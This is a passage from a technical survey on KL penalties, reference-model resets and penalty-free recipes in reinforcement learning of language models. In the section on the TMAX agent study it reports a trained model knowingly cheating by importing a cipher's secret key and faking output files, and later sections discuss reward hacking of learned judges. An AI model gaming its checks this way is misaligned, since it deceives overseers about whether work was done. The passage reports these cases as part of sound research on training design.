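3. The log-ratio is now zero on every token, so the KL and its gradient are zero too. The next step follows the reward alone.
4. Some recipes also clear the optimizer state. Optimizers such as Adam keep running averages of each weight's past gradients, which still contain the pull toward the old reference.
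5. As the policy moves away from its new reference, the penalty grows again.

In the example, resetting the reference model every 100 steps keeps the average step at 63% of its full length, and resetting it every 400 steps keeps the average at 25%.

A reset needs no extra memory on a system that already holds a separate reference model, because the copy of the current policy replaces the old reference. Developers who get the reference probabilities by switching off an adapter can no longer do so after a reset, and have to store a copy of the adapter each time they reset. Reference probabilities computed before a reset are out of date after it.

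### Resets on a schedule

Elastic Reset (2023), an early related method, resets the policy instead of the reference model. As Ackermann and colleagues describe it, the method keeps a moving average of the policy's weights. Every R steps, that average replaces the policy, and the average restarts from the initial model. This moves the policy back toward its earlier weights.

TR-DPO (2024) resets the reference in direct preference optimization, replacing it with the current policy after a set number of updates. It was meant to counter a known fault of DPO, which often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response. Ackermann and colleagues point out that GRPO, which trains on the policy's own responses, doesn't have this fault. If resets help GRPO, it must be for another reason.

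The best-known use in a large reasoning model is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a base model with β = 0.001, rewarding correct answers and correct formatting. Every 400 steps, it replaced the reference model with the latest policy. The run lasted 10,400 steps, so the reference changed 25 times before the end. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, though that gain reflects the whole training recipe, not just the resets. The first reinforcement learning stage of R1 used the same interval and β.

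According to DeepSeek, the policy can move far from the initial reference over thousands of steps, and updating the reference balances exploration against stability. The system generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 batches of 512, using one batch for each update step. Each reference lasted 400 steps, or 25 rounds of sampling, whereas PPO-style clipping sets a new trust region every round.

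### Resets in response to trouble

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) used resets to keep a 1.5-billion-parameter model improving through prolonged reinforcement learning, a recipe also known as ProRL. The starting model could already write coherent reasoning, and the researchers found that a small KL penalty (β = 0.0001) helped keep its outputs varied and its training stable. They trained it in eight consecutive runs on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following.

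ProRL had no fixed interval for resetting the reference model. It did so when validation scores fell or stopped rising, and the paper also describes resets after sudden jumps in the KL. Each hard reset also cleared the optimizer state. Training took about 16,000 GPU hours on 32 GPUs, or roughly three weeks. The paper's introduction mentions hundreds of thousands of steps, but that would leave less than 10 seconds for each. Average scores improved by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the logic puzzle gain came from formatting, because the starting model put its answers in the wrong kind of tag even on easy puzzles.

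The clearest evidence for the reset comes from the first two runs. The first run became unstable toward the end, and continuing it led to a sharp drop in performance on programming problems. After a hard reset, the second run used the same setup, and its validation scores kept rising. However, the reset both replaced the reference model and cleared the optimizer state, so it's unclear how much each contributed. In later stages, the developers changed more at once, adding data, penalizing responses that didn't end properly, doubling the number of responses per prompt and lengthening the context.

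*Scaling Up RL* justifies resets by saying that the KL term may come to dominate the loss, which makes policy updates smaller and smaller. The logged loss is a poor way to check this, because GRPO's advantages average zero within each group, which keeps the reward part of the loss close to zero even when the model is learning fast. It is better to compare gradients. With k3 in the loss, the penalty weights a token's gradient by β · (1 − r), where r is the reference probability divided by the policy's. For a token that is more likely under the policy than under the reference, this weight is less than 0.0001, while a typical advantage is around 1. To match that advantage, a token has to be about 10,000 times as likely under the reference model as under the policy. So if the penalty did slow this run, it probably acted through such rare tokens, or through many small penalty gradients that added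 up while the reward gradients partly canceled.

### A moving average as the reference

Zhang and Ba replace abrupt resets with a gradual one. Their reference model's weights are an exponential moving average of the policy's:

θ_ref ← η · θ_ref + (1 − η) · θ

The reference never moves if η = 1 and is fully reset at each update if η = 0. They recommend η = 0.99 with an update every 10 steps. At that setting, the old weights still make up half of the reference after 690 steps. If the policy moves at a steady pace, the reference lags about 1,000 steps behind it, so this reference changes more slowly than DeepSeek's.

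In the one-direction example, their equations show how a moving average prevents the policy from stalling. If the reference is updated at every step, the policy settles at a constant fraction of its full speed:

(1 − η) / (1 − η + α · β · λ)

For η = 0.99 and α · β · λ = 0.01, this is one half, compared with zero for a fixed reference. Training is stable as long as α · β · λ stays below 1 + η for the steepest direction. Above that limit, each update would carry the policy past its reference by more than the last. When α · β · λ is between η and 1 + η, the distance oscillates but still settles. The analysis assumes that the reward gradient and the curvature of the KL change very slowly.

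For mathematics, Zhang and Ba started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as *Scaling Up RL*. Average accuracy on six test sets was 43.0% before training, 50.3% after GRPO with a fixed reference and 52.8% with the moving average. On the competition problems in OlympiadBench, the moving average raised the score from 50.8% to 53.9%. It also improved the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was correct, so the gain didn't come from narrowing the model's answers.

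In the search-engine experiment described earlier, the moving average raised GRPO's accuracy from 31.2% to 34.8%. Most of the paper's main improvement on this task, to 42.3%, came from replacing k3 with the top-k estimate of the forward KL. With that estimate, η = 0.99 again outperformed a fixed reference. WARP (2024), an earlier method with a moving-average reference, reached only 10.6% in the same comparison, which Zhang and Ba attribute to its use of whole-response KL.

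### Is a reset only a weaker penalty?

Ackermann and colleagues tested this question directly on summaries of Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold measure. They trained proxy reward models on about 278,000 pairs of summaries labeled by the gold model, then used the gold model to compare each trained policy's summaries with reference summaries. The table shows how often the policy's summary won.

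| Model | Before preference training | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets | DPO | TR-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% | 45.9% | 45.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% | 68.0% | 66.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% | 48.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% | 71.6% | 73.4% |

Resets improved three of the four models by 8 to 16 points. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with resets beat the 2.8-billion-parameter model without resets. The runs with resets used a stronger penalty within each round. For the smaller Pythia model, Ackermann and colleagues searched β values from 0.03 to 0.08 with the fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets every 200 steps.

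No fixed β tried on the 1-billion-parameter model matched the resets, which suggests that a reset does more than weaken the penalty. A second test kept the original reference but lowered β to β/i in round i, so that each round had the same exact optimum as the corresponding round with resets. This schedule did better than a fixed β but worse than the resets.

A third comparison used a fixed reference at β = 0.06 in one run and resets at β = 0.3, five times as strong, in the other. By step 1,200, after five resets, both runs had roughly the same proxy reward, much as the identity predicts, but the run with resets produced clearly better summaries, as measured by gold reward.

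The proposed explanation is that resets lead training to flatter regions of the proxy reward. Within each round, the gradient first grew and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward leveled off, the gradient shrank, and random changes to the weights reduced the reward less. The proxy also became more accurate on the policy's summaries, as judged by the gold model. The next round then started from this region, and the penalty kept the policy near it, which lowering β while keeping the original reference does not do.

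This account implies that each round should continue well past the point where the reward stops rising. In a comparison of reset intervals over 1,500 total steps, longer rounds did give more gold reward for a given KL. Ackermann and colleagues settled on 200 steps because rounds of 400 required too much compute. *Scaling Up RL* does nearly the opposite and treats a plateau as a reason to reset.

Resets did not help in several of the same paper's experiments. The largest Qwen model was half a point worse with resets. TR-DPO did about as well as DPO, and Ackermann and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the absence of a reward model with sharp peaks that a policy could exploit. On AlpacaFarm, the general-instruction test, the fixed penalty did better at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

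The repeated AlpacaFarm runs fit the explanation less well. With the three initial policies and reward models, resets scored 2.8 and 0.5 points below the fixed penalty in two cases and 3.9 points above it in the third. If resets work by avoiding a reward model's errors, they should help most when those errors are common, but the improvement came with the most accurate reward model. Early stopping may explain the discrepancy. The researchers used win rate to decide when to end these runs, and the gradient shrinks only late in a round, so the runs may have ended before resets could help. The summarization result is good evidence that a reset can do more than weaken the penalty, but weaker evidence that it works by avoiding the reward model's errors.

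### How training can lose the best answer

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a different reason to reset, which applies even when the reward is perfect. Their theory starts from a quantity they call response coverage:

C(π) = average over prompts of 1 / π(best responses | x)

For one prompt, this is the expected number of samples needed to see a response with the highest possible reward, so a smaller number means better coverage. Best-of-n sampling from a base model with C = 6 fails to find such a response at most 6/n of the time, or at most 1% of the time for n = 600. But training samples from the current policy, so its progress depends on that policy's coverage, which training can make far worse than the base model's.

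Consider one prompt with a best answer worth 1, a good answer worth 0.95 and 10,000 wrong answers worth 0. The base model gives the best answer 17% of the time and the good one 60%. It spreads the other 23% evenly over the wrong answers. Each answer has its own logit, and the policy gradient for a logit is the answer's probability times its advantage. The average reward is 0.74, so the gradients are

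best answer: 0.17 × (1 − 0.74) = 0.044

good answer: 0.60 × (0.95 − 0.74) = 0.126

The good answer gains almost three times as fast because the policy already gives it more often. It takes probability first from the wrong answers and then from the best answer too. With exact gradients, the best answer's probability falls to about one in 200,000, while the average reward rises steadily from 0.74 to 0.95. At a learning rate of 0.2, this takes about 15 million steps. The best answer eventually recovers because its reward is above average, but it recovers slowly because its gradient is proportional to its tiny probability. If the good answer were worth 0.90, the gap in reward between the two would be twice as large, and the best answer would fall only to 1.7%, a low point about 3,000 times higher.

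Huang and colleagues prove that such collapse can be exponentially severe. Let ε be the shortfall from the highest possible average reward that the developers will accept, up to 1/64. Then there is a problem with one prompt, rewards of at most 1 and a base model with C no larger than 6, in which C grows to the order of

exp( c / √ε )

before the policy gets permanently within ε of the optimum. Here c is a positive constant. The number of steps grows at least in proportion to this peak. If c were 1, the peak would be about 22,000 for ε = 0.01 and about 485 million for ε = 0.0025. The theorem assumes exact gradients and a separate logit for every response, so neither sampling noise nor shared weights can be to blame.

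With a single question, the average reward can rise while the probability of a best answer falls only if some answers earn intermediate rewards. If every answer earned 0 or 1, the average reward would equal that probability. Many reinforcement learning tasks have intermediate rewards. *Scaling Up RL* rewards code by the share of tests it passes, and R1-Zero's training gave partial credit to wrong answers in the right format. With several questions and shared weights, the average can also rise while the chance of success on one question falls.

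### Why a penalty to the base model acts too late

The theorem covers every value of β, including zero. A penalty toward the base model gives a rare answer a bonus, but the bonus grows only with the logarithm of how rare the answer has become. At β = 0.001, an answer that has fallen from 17% to one in 200,000 gets a bonus of about 0.01 in reward, while its gradient has shrunk by a factor of more than 30,000.

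A large β would prevent the collapse but keep the policy from getting within ε of the optimum. In the example, the tilted distribution at β = 1 gives the best answer a probability of 21%, the good answer 69% and the wrong answers 10%. For the policy to choose the best answer nine times as often as the good one, β would have to be about 0.014. Huang and colleagues show that the penalty generally has to shrink in proportion to ε, so the policy can lose the best answers before the penalty pulls it strongly back toward the reference.

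Resets remove this conflict by keeping the penalty strong within each round. If every round uses β = 1 and reaches its exact optimum, the best answer's probability never falls from one round to the next. It reaches 21% after one round, 44% after 20 and 90% after 70. The final policy is the optimum for β = 1/70, as the identity implies, but training with resets gets there without passing through policies that produce the best answer too rarely to learn from it.

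Real rounds are never exact, so the central question is how much error the argument tolerates. After T rounds at strength β, Huang and colleagues guarantee

shortfall ≤ β · log(2C) / T

where C is the base model's coverage. They also guarantee that, on most prompts, the policy in every round gives a best response at least half as often as the base model. The condition is that each round ends very close to its own optimum, with a KL no larger than

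1 / ( 64 · C · T² · log(eT) )

For C = 6, β = 1 and a shortfall of 0.01, the theory requires 249 rounds, each solved to within about 6 billionths of a nat of its optimum. Nobody trains language models that precisely. Huang and colleagues note that recipes commonly take one to four gradient steps in the inner loop, and they suggest treating each round as a local problem to solve well.

For a simplified version of PPO and GRPO with resets, they prove that the steps and samples needed grow like 1/ε³, apart from logarithmic factors, instead of exponentially. A version of Kimi's loss, which resets its reference in every iteration, needs slightly more, on the order of 1/ε^3.5. This is because its use of the mean reward adds an extra pull toward the latest policy, and training has to take smaller rounds to control this error.

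The full guarantees assume that the model's internal features are frozen, that the reward and the policy's logits are linear functions of those features, and that a whole response is a single action. In practice, a language model generates a response token by token, and training changes all its weights. The lower bound is also a worst-case result. It shows that the failure occurs in a constructed problem, but not how often it occurs in language model training.

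The theory also can't account for the summarization result, in which two runs had similar proxy rewards but different gold rewards, because Huang and colleagues assume that the training reward is the true one. Their mechanism better fits long runs with verifiable rewards, where the main risk is that training stalls. A direct test would track the probability of known best answers in such runs with and without resets.

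### What resets give up

The theorem's convergence to the highest reward is a hazard when the reward is flawed. If the reference stays fixed, the optimal policy stops short of fully exploiting the reward. For a reward between 0 and R, the KL between that policy and the reference can't exceed R/β. After i rounds with resets, each solved exactly, the limit on KL from the original reference is i · R/β, which grows with the length of the run.

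How much protection resetting the reference removes depends on β. At β = 0.3, a fixed reference limits the optimum to 3.3 nats of KL per unit of reward, which is a real restraint. If the two parts of R1-Zero's reward were each worth at most 1, the total could reach 2, and at β = 0.001 the limit would be 2,000 nats before any reset. Replacing the reference 25 times therefore removes almost no protection, because the original penalty hardly bounded the optimum.

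Resets also don't make a learned reward safe to optimize for longer. In the second reinforcement learning stage of R1, DeepSeek kept most of the first stage's settings but used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that more steps with those rewards may lead to reward hacking.

A reset also builds the policy's current faults into the new reference. In the third run of *Scaling Up RL*, the model began repeating its answers and failing to stop. If the reference were copied at that point, the KL penalty would discourage the policy from unlearning this behavior. Similarly, if training has cut a correct solution's probability from 5% to 0.5% by the time of a reset, the new penalty pulls it toward 0.5% instead of 5%. And if a skill that the reward doesn't measure has weakened, the new penalty no longer helps restore it.

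Resetting the reference makes monitoring harder because the logged KL returns to zero each time. A sudden rise in KL can warn developers of a bug or a broken model, but they lose that signal if they respond by replacing the reference. They can preserve it by storing the original model and periodically measuring the distance to it on a fixed set of prompts.

Keeping a weak penalty toward the original model alongside a strong one toward the moving reference would again limit total drift. Zhu and colleagues do this for image generators. A policy trained with both penalties converges to the tilted distribution set by the weak one, however many times the other reference moves, according to the exact calculation for combined limits given earlier. For a language model, this requires a third set of weights in memory and another pass over every response. The weak penalty would also bring back some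 of the slowdown that resets are meant to remove.

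## Reasoning and agent recipes without the penalty

Setting β to zero avoids the slowdown that resets are meant to remove and eliminates the need for a reference model. Many developers of reasoning models did this in 2025, and developers of agents, which use tools such as a command line to carry out tasks over many steps, have often followed them. They argue that a model must move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning, that a program's check is harder to exploit than a learned reward, that the penalty discourages exploration at decisive tokens, and that the reference model uses memory and compute. Few of them tested the effect of removing the penalty on its own.

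### How far long reasoning has to move

DAPO, a 2025 paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point, so a limit on that distance is unnecessary. Mistral AI gave a related reason for omitting the penalty from its Magistral models that year. In its experience, a policy trained with GRPO moved far from the reference model even with the penalty.

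A fixed β constrains each token more tightly as responses get longer. For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL of the exact optimum can't exceed 1/β per response, or 25 nats at β = 0.04. That allows an average of 0.025 nats per token in a 1,000-token response but only 0.0025 in a 10,000-token response. Dividing each response's loss by its length, as GRPO does, doesn't loosen the limit, because it scales the reward and KL terms equally.

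A longer response doesn't always need a larger KL. If the reference model already reasons at length and solves a problem 10% of the time, a policy could in principle always solve it at a KL of 2.3 nats, whatever the length. The KL is large when the reference model rarely uses the reasoning habits the policy needs. Suppose a good solution requires the model to check its work at 20 points, and the reference model would do so 1% of the time at each. A policy that always checks has a KL of 20 × log(100), or 92 nats. The penalty is 3.7 at β = 0.04, far more than the reward for a correct answer, but only 0.09 at β = 0.001.

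The argument is therefore strongest when training starts from a base model, but even then it supports using a weak penalty as much as using none. DeepSeek's R1-Zero started from a base model and learned to reason with β = 0.001 and periodic resets of the reference model.

### Rewards that a program checks

The 2025 paper introducing Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, points out that a rule-based check, unlike a learned reward model, stays reliable when the policy moves away from the starting model. Lambert likewise argues that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. Consistent with this, the penalty helped in Ackermann and colleagues' grade-school mathematics experiments only when a language model judged the answers.

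Checks on agents' work are often much weaker than an exact match with a known answer. *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin et al., 2026) used a language model to write 14,601 command-line tasks, each with a program that tests the result. A second model judged that 76.4% of the tasks had tests too weak to confirm that the agent had finished the job, and that another 10.9% left the answer or the tests where the agent could find them. It found no problems in only 7.7%. The researchers had the model repair 12,440 of the faulty tasks and dropped the rest.

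Weak tests did not visibly ruin training, even at β = 0. In the first version of the paper, which used about 14,600 tasks, training raised a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on Terminal-Bench Lite, a benchmark of command-line tasks, from 41.9% to 57.2%. With the repaired tasks and a revised test setup, the score rose by a similar amount, from 49.4% to 65.6%. Training lasted only about 500 steps in both versions, so the policy had limited time to learn to exploit gaps in the tests.

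The trained model sometimes tried to cheat. In one benchmark task, it was supposed to break a cipher but imported the cipher's secret key instead. It wrote in its reasoning that this was cheating, then submitted the answer anyway. In another, it accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand. Both attempts scored zero.

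A weak KL penalty would do little to prevent this sort of cheating. Importing a module is ordinary code, to which the reference model may assign fairly high probability, and at β = 0.001 one extra unit of reward offsets 1,000 nats of KL divergence. Better tests address the problem more directly. The case for β = 0 on these tasks therefore depends more on the penalty being a poor defense against the reward's particular faults than on the reward being safe.

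### Exploration at decisive tokens

In *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025), Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud studied a small language model learning arithmetic and found that a few "critical tokens" strongly affected whether it reached the right answer. They used the pretrained model's uncertainty to identify those tokens and changed the penalty to allow more exploration there, which made reinforcement learning more efficient.

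The formula for the tilted distribution shows when a penalty would keep such a token's probability low. Suppose the reference model chooses the right token 0.1% of the time, and choosing it raises the chance of success by Δ if the rest of the policy stays the same. The best policy multiplies the token's odds by exp(Δ/β). The table shows the resulting probability.

| Gain in the chance of success, Δ | β = 0.04 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
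|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 0.35% | 13% | Nearly 100% |
| 100 percentage points | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The penalty matters for tokens that each help a little, and only when β is large relative to that help. If a token decides the whole outcome, its effect on the reward outweighs the penalty at all three values of β.

Removing the penalty also doesn't help the policy find the right token, which is the main difficulty. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so the gradient of the KL is zero. With or without a penalty, a token with a probability of 0.1% at a given position appears there in only about 6% of groups of 64 responses. The experiment by Vassoyan and colleagues is therefore better evidence for relaxing the penalty at selected tokens than for dropping it everywhere. It also covered only a small model on a simple task.

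### Memory and compute

Mistral AI also said that the computation needed to keep a reference model for Magistral was unjustified. A reference model does add computation, but only a modest amount compared with generating text. Ivison and colleagues used two machines for training and six for generating responses. Their trainer repeated part of its work to save memory, so an update took roughly as much computation as four forward passes. A reference model would add a fifth pass, increasing the work of the two training machines by about a quarter. If those machines were always busy, the extra work would occupy half a machine out of eight, or about 6% of the total.

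A saving of that size is a good reason to drop the penalty if it has no benefit, but not if it prevents a collapse. The penalty's memory use can matter more to a small group whose policy barely fits on its hardware.

### Collapse in long agent tasks

Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open recipe from 2025 that trains base models directly with PPO, has the clearest KL ablation among the early reasoning recipes. It compared a KL penalty in the reward, a KL term in the loss, and neither, and using neither worked best. That result applies to single answers with rule-based rewards, and agent training adds another problem.

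Ivison and colleagues found their runs unstable, and many collapsed after 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but gave a lower reward than runs without one, so they set β = 0 in the final recipe. The first version of the paper reports this comparison in one sentence, without the penalty's β or the rewards, so readers cannot tell how much the penalty lowered the reward or whether a weaker one would have avoided the drop.

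They stabilized training by other means:

- The DPPO mask described earlier, with a threshold of 0.1, half the value Qi and colleagues used in most of their large runs with the same measure.
- Higher numerical precision in the model's last layer, which greatly reduced the largest gaps between the inference engine's and the trainer's log-probabilities.
- Groups of 32 responses per task, which collapsed less than groups of 8.

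Instability increased once tasks took more than 10 turns, and it did not appear in pilot runs with fewer than 5. Errors have more chances to accumulate in a long task. For example, if numerical mismatch changed the agent's action in 2% of turns, it would affect about 10% of 5-turn attempts and 45% of 30-turn attempts. Lambert, a coauthor of the recipe, concludes that drift from the sampling policy, rather than from the initial model, has become the main cause of failure in agent training.

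A KL penalty toward the initial model only indirectly limits how far the policy drifts from the one that generated the samples. Suppose the sampling policy gave a token a probability of 0.9, the current policy gives it 0.5, and the reference model gives it 0.4. The penalty pulls the current probability slightly toward 0.4, which is further from 0.9. DPPO compares 0.5 with 0.9 and blocks updates that would lower the probability further.

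*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) reports an experiment in which GRPO trained a model on the Countdown number puzzle with one update per round of sampling and β = 0.001. The reward crashed to zero around step 900. The paper's own method, LGPO, blocks the updates that would change the policy most sharply. It trained smoothly and reached a higher reward without a reference model. The paper suggests that a KL penalty limits the average deviation from the reference model but doesn't stop a single sample from causing a damaging update.

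That experiment tried only one value of β. A companion experiment removed both the probability ratio and clipping from the objective, and training collapsed within 120 to 180 steps in both runs. A strong enough KL loss stabilized training. Shah and colleagues also stabilized training on Countdown with stale samples at β = 0.005, five times the value that failed here. A penalty toward the reference model can therefore prevent some collapses, but a penalty that strong may also hold back learning, as Ivison and colleagues found.

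The final recipe did not noticeably damage related skills. In the paper's first version, the trained model's score on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, rose from 44.0% to 53.5%. Its accuracy on AIME mathematics problems rose from 73.3% to 91.1% when it could use the command line. These tests don't cover skills further from the training tasks, such as conversation or creative writing.

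### What the Kimi models use

According to Lambert, Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. horizon-llm's *OpenKimi*, a project that implements the K1.5 and K2 algorithms, classifies them as policy mirror descent, which regularizes each round toward the latest policy. The two descriptions are compatible because the latest policy is not the kind of reference policy Lambert means.

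The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) uses the loss described earlier for K1.5, which regularizes toward the previous policy with strength τ but not toward the model before reinforcement learning.

Moonshot AI changed the loss for the next model. With ρ for a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the previous one, the objective in the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) averages the following over all tokens:

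ρ · (r − r̄) − τ · (log ρ)²

Here r̄ is the average reward for the question. The second term is 2τ times k2, with the previous policy in place of the reference model. Using k2 in the loss gives the gradient of the reverse KL when the samples are fresh, so this term is effectively a KL penalty without a fixed target.

The first term also has a mask. If log ρ falls outside a set interval, the reward no longer affects that token, whether its advantage is positive or negative. PPO would still let the reward move the token's probability back, but in the Kimi objective only the squared term does that. For a token with log ρ = 0.7 and an upper limit of 0.5, the reward contributes nothing, and the squared term contributes −1.4τ times the gradient of the token's log-probability. Moonshot AI describes the mask as essential for stability in long tasks with many tool calls.

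Lambert's description also covers K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. Moonshot AI first trained nine specialist models and then combined them by distillation, according to *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes on the model by Diogenes / Oratis.

### DeepSeek's penalty by domain

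For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek kept the KL term but varied its strength by domain. It found that a relatively weak penalty, or none, can give better results in some domains, such as mathematics. Its report doesn't include the coefficients or the comparison.

The domains share one policy, so the objective has the form

maximize Σ_d p_d · ( E_d[r] − β_d · KL_d )

where p_d is the share of prompts from domain d and KL_d is the distance from the reference model on those prompts. Setting β_d to zero for mathematics lets the model change how it solves problems. A positive β_d for writing still pulls the model's writing back toward the reference model, including when mathematics training has changed it through the shared weights. This works only if writing prompts appear throughout training. A separate mathematics stage with no penalty would leave nothing to protect the model's writing.

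DeepSeek-V3.2 also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which makes it easier to set a meaningful β_d for each domain.

DeepSeek has since changed the stage that combines the domains. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it trains a separate specialist for each domain with GRPO, using settings close to those in its earlier work. Its low-precision training system covers reference models as well as the policy. The similar settings and the support for reference models suggest that some specialist runs still use a KL penalty, though DeepSeek's description of those runs gives no β.

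Distillation then replaces the mixed reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-V3.2. A single student writes its own responses, and training minimizes

Σ_i w_i · KL(π_θ ‖ π_i)

where π_i is the i-th specialist and w_i its weight. This is the reverse KL that the usual penalty measures, but with no reward and with more than ten teachers in place of one reference model. If the weights sum to one and every teacher applies to the same prompt, the best student is the normalized geometric mean of the teachers. For instance, two equally weighted teachers that give an answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, out of two possible answers, produce a student that gives it 0.75. The intention is for the student to learn mainly from the teacher that fits the task, such as the mathematics specialist on a mathematics problem.

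The usual shortcut for estimating this KL uses log(π_i/π_θ) for each sampled token as its advantage, which is the same as putting k1 in the reward. DeepSeek says this gives noisy gradients and often makes training unstable, so it uses the full next-token distribution instead. To save memory, it stores the output of each teacher's last internal layer and recomputes the probabilities when needed. For a model with the dimensions of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that means storing 7,168 numbers per position instead of about 128,000. A laboratory that runs more than ten teachers this way could also run one reference model, so compute and memory alone are unlikely to determine whether it uses one.

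### Tests and adoptions

The table separates recipes whose developers compared training with and without the penalty from those whose developers adopted the change along with others.

| Recipe | Penalty toward a fixed reference | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | None | Better results | Ablation of both placements |
| DAPO | None | Long reasoning moves far from the start | Adopted |
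| Dr. GRPO | None | Rule-based reward, lower cost | Adopted, citing Open-Reasoner-Zero |
| Magistral | None | Policy moves far anyway, cost | Adopted |
| Olmo 3 | None | Less restricted updates | Adopted, with no instability reported |
| GLM-5 | None | Faster improvement | Adopted, according to Lambert |
| TMax | None | Higher reward | Comparison without figures |
| Kimi K2 and K2.5 | None, but a penalty toward the previous policy | Stable learning | Adopted |
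| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Varies by domain | Different domains benefit from different strengths | Comparison without figures |

The recipes without a penalty are weaker evidence for dropping it than their number suggests, because several cite one another and most also changed the clipping range, the data or the loss. Their success disproves the older view that a language model necessarily degenerates without the penalty, but it doesn't show that a small β would have made those models worse.

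Defaults also differ from published recipes. Lambert notes that open-instruct, an open training codebase, uses a fixed β of 0.05 in the loss by default, but Ivison and colleagues built their recipe on the same code and set β to zero.

### What took over the penalty's work

The KL penalty served several purposes, and recipes without it use separate tools for them. Masking and other limits on each update step keep training stable, but preserving earlier skills requires a different method.

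For Kimi K2, Moonshot AI added a supervised loss on a set of hand-selected, high-quality examples, which it calls a PTX loss. OpenAI's InstructGPT used a similar term in 2022, with text from pretraining, to repair losses on standard language benchmarks. Such a loss raises the probability of the chosen text directly:

maximize J_RL + γ · E_data[ log π_θ(y | x) ]

J_RL is the reinforcement learning objective, and γ sets the weight of the examples. Like any supervised loss, this term amounts to a forward KL penalty toward selected text instead of a reference model. It can train the policy to write better than the starting model, which a penalty toward that model can't do, but it protects only the skills that the examples cover. Moonshot AI reports substantially better generalization across domains.

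Distillation from specialists is another way to preserve skills. A mathematics specialist can lose its writing ability without harming the final model, as long as the final model learns writing from another specialist. According to DeepSeek, this largely avoids the performance loss that often comes from merging weights or training on mixed rewards. Specialists therefore need less protection during training than a single model that has to keep every skill, which may be one reason laboratories can use weak penalties or none at that stage.

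Targeted measures can also help keep a model's output readable. DeepSeek-V3.2's reward for reasoning and agent tasks includes a term for language consistency. DeepSeek found that excluding very unlikely tokens in both sampling and training, as described earlier, also helped keep the language consistent. Both measures address a known problem, while the KL penalty also discourages changes that nobody anticipated.

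### Where a judge supplies the reward

Dropping the penalty is riskier when the reward comes from a learned model or a judge. Step limits don't prevent a policy from slowly learning to exploit such a reward, and the evidence from mathematics that supports dropping the penalty doesn't apply here. Runs without a penalty did worse on the AlpacaFarm instructions. Adding one isn't always enough, though, since Liu and colleagues saw similar hacking of a judge at every β they tried.

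Moonshot AI and DeepSeek have concentrated on the judge instead. Kimi K2 compares its own responses in pairs against written criteria, some of which are meant specifically to prevent reward hacking. During training, Moonshot AI keeps updating this judge on tasks with verifiable answers so that its standards adjust as the policy changes. It also checks for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. For Kimi K2.5, the company uses several sets of criteria to avoid overfitting to one.

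DeepSeek-V4 uses the policy itself, rather than separate reward models that output a single score, to judge responses against criteria for each task. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek says this makes scoring highly robust and requires few human annotations.

A model that judges its own responses creates a new risk, because the judge can acquire the same blind spot as the policy. If training makes the model more likely to produce confident but unsupported claims, it may also score such claims more highly, and the reward would rise even though the answers had not improved. Practice on verifiable tasks should help the judge recognize a wrong calculation. It offers less protection against flattery or a persuasive style, which can't be checked against an answer key. Neither company's description of these judges includes a test of how much reward hacking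 the safeguards prevent.

Training on mixed rewards combines this risk with the risk of forgetting. Without a penalty, the smallest model in the chat training described earlier lost nearly all its mathematical skill while its chat reward rose. A recipe that drops the penalty for mathematics and later adds judged conversation would face both risks in the later stage. Varying β by domain is a sensible response, but it also needs a public ablation that compares training on the same mixture of tasks with no penalty, with one β for everything, and with a separate β for each source of reward.
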